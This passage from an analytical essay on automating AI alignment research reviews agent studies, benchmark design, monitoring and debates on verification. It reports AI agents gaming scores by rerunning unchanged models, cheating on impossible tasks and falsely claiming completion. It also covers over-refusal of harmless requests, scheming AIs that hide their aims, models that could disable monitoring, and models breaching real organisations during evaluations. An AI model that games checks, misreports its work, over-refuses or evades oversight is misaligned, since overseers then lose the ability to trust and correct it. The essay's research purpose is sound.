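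These studies examined training, and none of them changed the cost or latency of the check. No published experiment appears to have varied all four dimensions independently. One could do so by starting with small research tasks that already have a good check and making it worse artificially:

| Dimension | Good version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each check takes $2 from a fixed budget | Each check takes $100 |
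| Latency | The verdict arrives after half an hour | The verdict arrives after 8 hours |
| Noise | The exact score | The score plus a random error |
| Coverage | The score counts every requirement | The score omits some requirements |

The researchers would randomly assign runs to the 16 combinations. They would grade every final result on all the requirements, without the added noise. Since the same model would attempt the same tasks in every combination, differences in training or in the need for new ideas couldn't explain the effect of the check. To see whether the need for new ideas changes that effect, experts could sort the tasks beforehand into those that known techniques can solve and those that probably need new ones.

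People would have to attempt the tasks too, because speed-up compares progress with and without AI. At the average prices in TasteVal, ten runs of each combination would cost about $45,000 with the best AI model and $1.5 million with experts. The human runs could therefore cover only the good check and the four checks with a single fault. If results on one task have a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, 160 AI runs would measure the average effect of each dimension with a standard error of about 0.16*σ*. Measuring the interactions with the same precision would take four times as many runs.

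This experiment could test several predictions from the calculations for the sycophancy team. Raising the cost of a check should reduce the agents' advantage over people. Noise should do more harm when checks are expensive, because agents can't afford to repeat them. Poor coverage should do the most harm when checks are cheap and fast, because agents then have the most chances to find a gap. If all four faults instead reduced the agents' results by similar amounts in every combination, a single score would be good enough.

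A much cheaper first step would be to give agents the same software tasks with and without permission to run the tests. If they did much worse without the tests, that would support Greenblatt's view that access to tests during the work matters most. If they did only slightly worse, that would suggest training explains more of the gap.

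## Automated alignment studies rated on the four dimensions

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, comes from three studies that Anthropic published in 2026. In each, AI agents proposed methods, trained models and read the scores with little human help. The researchers kept the checks cheap and fast by narrowing the problem. This reduced coverage, and they then spent money and effort to recover some of it.

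### Weak-to-strong supervision

If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, a teacher who makes mistakes will have to train a student who could do better. In the weak-to-strong study, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues imitated this situation with two small language models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. For each pair of chatbot replies, the teacher labelled the one it predicted people would prefer. The agents then looked for ways to train the student well on these labels, some of which were wrong.

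The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let *w* be the teacher's accuracy, *c* the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and *a* the accuracy of a student trained with the agents' method. Then

PGR = (*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%. A student that only copies the teacher has a PGR of 0, while one that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. Here the gap is 20 points, so an error of 1 point in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

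Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, sharing their findings and code. Their best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of those scored 0.23.

The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. The agents made much more progress for similar money. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they received the code for the human-tuned methods and could invent new ones, while the researchers only tuned existing methods.

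Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so an agent had time for more than 40 runs in a row in its share of the 800 hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that running so many quick experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. It also acknowledges that the researchers deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success.

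### Unlimited scoring and transfer to other tasks

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score on the test data each time. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' working files, but the scores revealed some information about them. The scores also helped to choose the winner, so this wasn't a held-out test in the sense used here. Wen and colleagues make the same point about their own test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next, which risks the winner's curse.

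Only a very strict cap on submissions, around ten in hundreds of hours of work, would have prevented this. With looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and carried on as before. But a cap of ten would also have removed most of the advantage of a quick check.

The researchers tested whether two of the methods also worked for judging maths answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

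Noise can't explain most of the 0.97, because a lucky score on chat data wouldn't carry over to maths. The code results show a problem with coverage, because a method can depend on something that one task provides and another doesn't.

Testing on a new task was more informative than testing on harder examples of the same task. When agents worked directly on maths and code, they found patterns in the data that gave high scores without help from the teacher. Those patterns also held in the separate, harder test data, so the usual test of generalisation didn't reveal them. The researchers therefore limited the main search to chat data, where such patterns were harder to find.

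### The trial on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, while the most effective one had 0.97.

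The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from how strongly the student favours one reply over the other. It then trains the student on the corrected labels. On the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the student's knowledge because they asked it to pick A or B immediately, without reasoning first. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used in the search.

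One trial of one method is weak evidence about production models in general, and a gain within the noise doesn't prove that the method is useless. Still, the researchers have not shown that a search with a nearly perfect score helped in the setting a developer would care about. The limit was coverage. They had tested on two extra tasks, run the production trial and done a lot of work to remove shortcuts from the data. But the extra tasks came after the main search, so they could show that a method didn't transfer but couldn't steer the agents towards one that did. Wen and colleagues recommend that future agents search on several datasets at once.

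### Ten alignment failures

In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten alignment failures one at a time in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised requests for harmful help). Each attempt was a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that failure.

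An attempt's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If an attempt leaves any benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score, a geometric mean of three benchmarks, was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been 36%, which would have made the weak result easier to miss.

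The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The search cost about $1,150, excluding evaluations. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model calls, and 150 half-hour training runs add about $190 at the chip price used in TasteVal. The total is slightly less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

The researchers then tested the methods in three ways that the agents could not optimise for directly:

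- **A hidden benchmark.** For sycophancy, this was a set of conversations in which the user keeps pushing back. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. For some failures the researchers couldn't find a separate benchmark and held back part of one that the agents were already using, which is an easier test.
- **An audit.** Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge, also an AI model, then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation.
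- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

The audit is the cleanest of these tests because its results did not influence the choice of method. The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading method to audit and try on larger models.

### Searching with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens without the extra benchmarks. One team of agents tried to defend a model against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it reads) and received scores from a single benchmark. Their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, where the figure was −12%.

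In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with a different benchmark for each team. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but when the researchers tested each team's best method on three other benchmarks, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single benchmark can also reward a model for refusing everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that didn't. In the worst case, the trained model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. A model could score well on the benchmark even if it refused nearly everything, so the researchers needed a separate test with harmless requests.

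In these experiments, one benchmark was too few, but three to five were enough for some of the gains to carry over to new tests. Chen and colleagues didn't try two, and they didn't compare sets of similar benchmarks with sets of different ones. Variety probably matters as well as number, and they required each benchmark to differ from the others in its subject, data, scoring or type of conversation. They also read about 25 questions and 25 model answers before accepting a benchmark. When the full benchmark took longer than about 30 minutes to run, they used smaller samples or faster judges.

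### When higher scores stop meaning safer models

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, using 100 conversations for each method. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
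| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the leaderboard was already about as safe as the winner. If this holds more generally, much of the later search improved benchmark scores without improving the behaviour that the audit measures. We would expect that from a check with partial coverage. But Chen and colleagues point out that small models with half an hour of training might have little room to improve, or that steady returns might look flat on this scale. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question.

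In another experiment, the agents could train only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, the winning method from this search scored higher on the benchmarks than the winner of the ordinary search but did worse in the audit, where it barely improved on the untrained model. For power seeking, the novel method only matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audit. These results are a good reason to audit several leading methods before choosing one, as long as the chosen method is then evaluated on a further test.

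### Noise in the scores and the capability tests

The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. If an untrained model gets 50% right on one of them and a trained model gets 80%, the method has closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score, with a standard error of almost 6 points. If three benchmarks all look like this, the geometric mean has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Among 150 equally good methods with independent errors of this size, the luckiest would score almost 9 points too high.

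This is only a rough guide, because all the methods are tested on the same questions, so their errors overlap, and the training seed adds noise. Chen and colleagues caution that the best of about 150 scores is biased upwards, but they give no figure. The bias could hardly explain the 82% they report for deception, though it could matter for the 26% on sycophancy.

Results also vary between whole searches. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the best sycophancy score fell from 23% to 17%. But the comparison used only one run of each version, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than six percentage points, so the value of sharing results remains uncertain.

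Noise also weakened the test for side effects. Every method had to pass short tests of general knowledge, maths and instruction following, with 200 to 300 questions each. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, so a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as a failure.

Instruction-following scores fell for the reported methods on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but drops on all ten are unlikely to be, even though some of the methods started from the same model. The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), said the methods preserved general capability. The later version says they "largely" preserved it, which fits the results better.

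Detecting drops half as large would take about four times as many questions. That would add a lot of testing across 1,601 attempts but little for ten winners, so the researchers could have kept the short tests during the search and run longer ones on the winners at the end.

### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, had each published on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea faithfully and trained the model with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

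The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas. Each agent could learn from about 30 rounds of its own and read the results of four other agents. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between researchers and agents. It also doesn't measure speed-up in the sense used here, which would require people to have the same check as the agents.

The lack of feedback hurt the human ideas. Every one of them scored zero on social bias and reward hacking. Under the scoring rules, a method can score zero because it fails a capability test or leaves even one benchmark unimproved, and a researcher who saw the result might have been able to fix either problem.

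According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. These figures compare the winners of whole searches with the average of six untested ideas. The difference between the best of each was much smaller, with the agents' method "20% better" than the top human proposal. Both methods used the same basic idea of training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents' version had more refinements, of the kind that repeated testing helps to find.

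Starting from a human idea also made little difference. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with one and 30 that didn't, and the two groups reached similar scores. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made their early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods.

The weak-to-strong agents did benefit from different starting points. When Wen and colleagues gave them no separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their final PGR was almost three times the human baseline instead of more than four times. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. One possibility is that agents with a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard soon find the same good methods wherever they begin.

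### Rerunning an unchanged model

After the searches, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning. A second review confirmed attempted cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents also tried to break other rules of the study, but none of those attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

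Only one rerun reached the top three, and the researchers didn't report it as a winning method. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, since Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat.

Agents benefit from rerunning an evaluation because the leaderboard rewards the highest score. If it showed the average of all scores for the same model, a rerun would be as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Any reruns would make the check less noisy, and the designers wouldn't have to pay for more evaluations than they already do.

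For this study too, coverage was the main limit. The researchers improved it by using several benchmarks per failure, tests for side effects, a review of each program before training, hidden benchmarks and audits. With these checks, they found that the gains extended beyond the benchmarks that guided the search. But all the failures were familiar enough to have benchmarks already, the models were small, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only after days of work.

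### Claude Sonnet 5 and an early Claude Opus 4.8

The third study, from the same paper by Chen and colleagues, used a model much closer to one a company would release. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by a general index. The early version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

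Testing ten failures with three to five benchmarks each would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per attempt. The researchers instead used one Petri audit to rate all ten failures from the same set of conversations. This made the check faster and cheaper, but it also gave the agent new ways to score well without making the model safer. So they rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests.

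Two searches, each a week long, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters show how much these extra tests can matter. To combine ten ratings, the researchers took the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share of failures that improved. If a method closes 20% of the gap on nine failures and leaves the tenth unchanged, it scores 18%. With an ordinary geometric mean it would score zero, and the agent would get no feedback on the nine improvements.

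On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48.0%, the highest in the search, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, as did every other method that scored above 21.6%. Without the test for refusals, the agents would have appeared to make more than twice as much progress.

The larger models also made each attempt more expensive. Twelve agents each had eight H100 chips for seven days. That is 16,128 chip-hours, or about $40,000 at TasteVal's rate. The search on the smaller of the two models produced 341 attempts, so each used up to $118 of chip time, compared with about $1.25 for half an hour on one chip. The model calls would add about $8,000 at $4 per agent-hour, so a cheaper agent would have saved little.

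In the Opus 4.8 study, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. To keep each attempt cheap and fast, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent new training methods.

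This is the most impressive of the three results, but also the hardest to interpret. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search. The researchers presumably didn't choose the released model by picking the best of many scores on this audit, so its 72% probably has less upward bias. Its training also had to cover far more than these ten failures.

That is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's claim that the winning solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. The comparison seems to be based on numbers of training examples, and a procedure that covers more behaviour would need more of them.

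Coverage of the model was much better here than in the earlier studies, but coverage of its behaviour depended heavily on one audit. Chen and colleagues report no hidden benchmark for this run, though they used hidden benchmarks for the small models. A fairer comparison would run a different audit on both versions of Opus 4.8, preferably after the agent's version had finished training.

### The ratings side by side

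Cost and latency were low enough in all three studies for agents to make dozens or hundreds of attempts. Noise inflated the winning scores and hid some side effects, but coverage was the biggest limit on what a developer can learn from the results.

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten alignment failures | Sonnet 5 on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Good: about $18,000 for the search | Very good: half an hour of training on one chip per attempt | Not published, probably much higher per attempt |
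| Latency | Good: under 2 hours per training run | Good: about 30 minutes of training, plus evaluation | Probably good: over 50 attempts in about 60 hours |
| Noise | Fair: unlimited scoring on the same test data | Fair: about 200 examples per benchmark, and weak tests for side effects | Uncertain: the best of over 50 scores on one audit |
| Coverage | Poor: one task and one pair of small models | Fair: several benchmarks and an audit, but small models and familiar failures | Fair: a production-grade model, but ten failures and one audit |
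| Main limit | Coverage of other tasks and models | Coverage of other failures, abilities and later training | Coverage of behaviour outside the audit |
| What the designers paid to improve the check | Two further tasks, a production trial and work to remove shortcuts | Three to five benchmarks per failure, capability tests, program reviews, hidden benchmarks and audits | Audits of a much larger model and tests for side effects |

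## Alignment questions whose full check is late, unsafe or missing

The failures in the Anthropic studies were familiar enough to have benchmarks, so agents could quickly test whether a new method reduced them. Other failures might appear only after a model has worked for days, or only once in thousands of runs. Some questions are dangerous to test directly, and for others researchers have little except argument.

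### Failures that take days to appear

Chen and colleagues warn that developers may need many long runs to observe these slow failures reliably. If so, alignment would keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Suppose the sycophancy team worries that its model sometimes starts hiding problems from the user near the end of a three-day project. By the rule of three, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs to conclude that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 projects. At $4 an hour for an agent, each run costs $288, so testing one recipe would cost $864,000 and testing 150 would cost about $130 million.

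The 3,000 runs would take almost 25 years one after another. With enough computing power, the team could do them all at once but would still wait three days for the results. That allows at most 27 rounds in twelve weeks, compared with the agent's 1,344 when the check takes half an hour.

The team could shorten the wait by saving the files and conversations from the third day of earlier projects and starting each new model from there. An eight-hour test would then cost $32 instead of $288. But the old model would have done the first two days, so the test wouldn't show anything the new model would do differently in those days.

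Long tasks also slow down capability research, since a developer improving an agent for three-day projects has to wait three days for each result too. Alignment research differs more in how rare some of the failures it studies are. Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 200 runs of each version, while telling a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes 24,000. A failure that occurred in one project in five would be about as easy to study as an ordinary skill. The warning is therefore most convincing for failures that are rare and take a long time to appear.

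Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that the long experiments go to the most promising ones. They also suggest looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Such a test is an early indicator and carries the risks seen in the CAST trial.

### Failures without a benchmark

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Without a benchmark, agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation. They also propose a forecaster that learns from past generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will have.

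The first idea looks easier, because somebody has already seen the failure. The forecaster would have few generations to learn from, and the records would leave out any failures that nobody noticed. Its forecasts could still help a developer decide what to test, but a forecast of no new failures would be weak evidence of safety.

### Checks that are too dangerous to run

A developer can't safely find out whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is aligned by releasing it and watching what happens. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Griffin argues that this could make alignment research harder to automate than research on making AI more capable. Griffin wrote the note for colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

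The argument starts from a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but it may kill them. A petri dish experiment is safe but may not predict the drug's effect in people.

A developer of an AI meant to make money can move towards direct tests in fairly small steps, scoring the AI on a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole company. The later steps carry financial and legal risks, but an irresponsible company could probably survive several failures and learn from them. Griffin adds that a task without clear criteria often has a measurable effect later. For example, it's hard to judge whether a research idea is good, but a good one eventually raises benchmark scores.

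Alignment may have no such series of steps. The direct test could be catastrophic, and a safe substitute, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may reward research that only looks good. Griffin concludes that if this difference persists while AI systems improve their successors, automated alignment could fail even if alignment is solvable.

How serious this is depends partly on how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's models, and partly on whether capabilities rise gradually or jump. A commenter on the note replies that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Small gaps help because tests on one generation then cover more of what matters in the next. But a model's behaviour could still change suddenly after a small gain in ability, for instance when it first becomes able to switch off its monitoring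 software.

### Whether safety is a fifth dimension

The simplest way to rate a dangerous check is to count the expected harm as part of its cost. Suppose each run of a $2 check has a 1% chance of causing damage that costs $1 million to repair. The expected harm adds $10,000 to the cost of each run, so the agent makes only 12% more attempts per dollar than the researcher, instead of 200 times as many. If the possible harm exceeds any budget, this method correctly allows no attempts.

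However, chips cost about the same whether a recipe turns out well or badly, while the harm from an unsafe check depends on the recipe. Releasing a model might do a great deal of damage if it is misaligned and none if it is aligned. To estimate the expected harm, the team would need to know how likely the model is to be misaligned, which is what it wanted the check to reveal. Much of the harm may also fall on other people and never appear in the team's budget.

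Safety therefore makes more sense as a condition that a check has to meet before anyone rates it. If the full check is unsafe, the team rates the safe substitutes instead, and their main weakness will usually be coverage. Griffin's argument then depends on whether any safe check responds to what matters in a superhuman model.

Tests of capability can be unsafe too. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. In August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The halted evaluations could produce no new results. Stricter isolation would make such tests safer but might make them less realistic, which would reduce their coverage.

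### Carlsmith's plan for conceptual research

Some alignment questions have no full check, not even a dangerous one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For the kind that is easiest to evaluate, they check whether a number went up. For "normal science", they have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or go through a proof. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it.

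Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on the checks available when someone needs to judge it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith excludes it because physicists could test its predictions.

On this view, much alignment research is normal science, with the advantage that researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat experiments as fast as computers can run them. The conceptual part of alignment research includes working out how an AI might become dangerous and writing a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use. People have a poor record of settling questions like these, as the long disagreements in philosophy show.

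Carlsmith proposes automating the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using a huge amount of it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in that field with the help of an AI that never saw those results in training. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether an AI helps people who missed the mistakes to find them. In both cases somebody knows the right answer, so researchers can measure how well the method works before relying on it for questions where nobody knows the answer.

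The plan uses research with cheap, fast checks to improve the coverage of a much weaker check. Its fairly modest target is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, so the evaluation only has to be good enough to get work of that standard. It doesn't have to settle every question about superintelligence.

Carlsmith also finds it somewhat reassuring that sycophancy and cheating spoil commercial research too, which gives companies good reasons to solve these problems. But they might solve them late if they concentrate on automating AI research before sciences such as biology. A flawed safety case may also leave no chance to try again, while a failed training run usually wastes only money and time.

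The hardest step is moving from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of people without training in physics could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AIs debate it. This part of the argument also assumes that the AI isn't scheming, or secretly working against its developers' aims. A scheming AI could help honestly whenever it suspected that the researchers already knew the answer.

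### The dispute over ease of verification

Several commenters under the essay questioned how it divides up research. One gave the example of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, which some sources put at about 1 millisecond and others at about 10. The commenter believes the researchers behind the shorter figure actually measured how long the chemicals took to leave the gap between two cells, and wrongly assumed that the chemicals left mainly through reabsorption.

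The fault is in coverage, so repeating the experiments would confirm both figures without exposing it. Somebody has to ask whether the experiments measure what their authors think they measure. The commenter expects some experimental alignment papers to have the same fault, which would make conceptual work essential to normal science too.

Carlsmith replied that suggesting such an explanation takes conceptual thinking, but an experiment can probably test it once suggested. The commenter accepted the definition but saw a problem in training an AI to do this work. When an AI points out an idea that a paper is missing, a researcher can usually confirm it, but there is no similar way to confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing.

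Researchers can sometimes estimate how many faults two reviewers have both missed. Suppose an AI finds 12 faults in a paper, a person finds 10, and 6 are the same. If the reviewers work independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the AI has found about 60% of the faults, because it found 6 of the person's 10. The paper then has about 20 faults, of which the reviewers have found 16. But if both tend to notice the same kinds of fault, they might have 9 in common. The estimate would then be about 13, which is the number they have found, so the paper would seem to have no faults left even if many remained.

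Another commenter suggested a lower standard, that the AI only be about as good as human researchers at raising important points. Carlsmith added that an AI asked for a better model architecture could also fail to mention its best idea, so the problem doesn't show that alignment is harder to automate than capabilities. The first commenter largely agreed that whatever stops an AI from doing good conceptual work would hold back ordinary science too. This is a good answer on the relative speed of the two fields, but overlooking a flaw in a safety case could do much more harm than overlooking a better architecture.

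A third participant called the three categories a distraction and argued that only ease of verification matters. They said people with good judgement often work out a scientific answer from hints, then collect evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. They argued that bad ideas last longer in philosophy because nobody can collect that kind of evidence. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what matters in the end, but wanted to be clear about what makes one field easier to verify than another.

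A single scale, like a single score for checkability, wouldn't show what to fix. Carlsmith's conceptual category combines two different problems. Predictions about the future have a full check that arrives too late to help, so researchers can practise instead on events that have already happened but came after a model's training data ends. Many questions in philosophy have no full check at any date.

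### Errors that reviewers don't notice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about automated research, even if none of the agents is scheming. They imagine each generation of agents helping to show that the next is safe. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. They argue that this estimate could be confident but badly wrong. Griffin works at the same institute and contributed to the paper, so the two arguments are not independent.

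Tasks are difficult to check when they have no clear criteria and people make systematic errors in judging them. A lack of criteria alone doesn't make a task difficult, since people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define exactly what one looks like. It is harder to decide whether a model's good score on an honesty benchmark means that it will be honest when the stakes are high. If most reviewers make the same mistake about this, adding more reviewers won't help.

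Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
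- Agents that share weights and training data may also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.
- Agents produce more research, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry and makes connections between results harder to trace.
- A method for aligning superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The first reason has the clearest mechanism, the same selection effect that comes from searching against any partial check, but the direct evidence for it is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that agents make serious errors, but the testers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

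Some evidence suggests that agents produce similar work. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their agents' sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and that 95% of the methods for power seeking used one general technique. But Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which human researchers also read. Agents that use the same method also don't always make the same mistake.

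Their project avoided part of the problem by using benchmarks chosen in advance to judge which methods worked, though people still had to choose good benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues expect more trouble once agents invent their own measures, because all later work that optimises a flawed measure will inherit the flaw.

### Combining evidence that shares an assumption

A developer can combine papers badly even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that a safe model would always produce and a scheming model would produce half the time. If the developer initially gives scheming a 50% probability, and the papers are independent, that probability falls to about 0.1%.

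Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the reassuring result every time. The chance that a scheming model produces all ten results is then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Testing the theory itself would help much more. If new experiments cut the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1%.

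Researchers may not know which assumptions their papers share. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections can change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, the developer has to trust its choice.

Methods such as AI debate try to break a difficult judgement into parts that people can evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions have no satisfactory way to recombine parts that are uncertain and connected. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed mapping such connections with networks of linked probabilities.

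### What would change each view

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case needs some judgement that experiments can't replace. The larger disagreement is about experimental alignment research, which he considers roughly as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. Bowkis and colleagues see difficult judgements throughout it, from choosing which behaviours to test to deciding what a result implies, and the neuroscience example supports their view.

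But later experiments often correct such mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and the field gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A company might, however, release a dangerous model long before a correction arrives, so part of the dispute is about latency. Faster experiments make Carlsmith's plan more promising, while faster growth in capabilities leaves less time to find mistakes.

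| Position | What it turns on | Evidence that would weaken it | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: alignment may improve more slowly than capability | Latency, and the cost of finding rare failures | Short tests rank methods in the same order as runs lasting days | Serious failures keep appearing in long runs after models pass the short tests |
| Griffin: alignment may lack safe, direct feedback | Coverage of the checks that are safe to run | Alignment methods keep working, unchanged, on each new generation | Methods often fail when models gain a new ability |
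| Carlsmith: checkable research can help automate the rest | Coverage that experiments can improve | Evaluation methods that work on known answers fail in unfamiliar fields | Non-experts with AI help reach the experts' verdicts in many fields |
| Bowkis and colleagues: automated research may contain errors that nobody detects | Coverage gaps that reviewers share, and connected evidence | Reviewers find nearly all the serious errors in realistic AI-written research | Errors survive several different kinds of review |

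The last two positions lead to similar experiments. Carlsmith would plant mistakes in arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues would have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones that training leaves behind. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. The agents would then make their own mistakes, and the known results would expose some of them.

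The reviewers would need a very high success rate. If they found 27 of 30 serious errors, the measured rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. Even if the true rate were 90% and they found each error independently, they would miss at least one error in about 41% of safety assessments that contained five.
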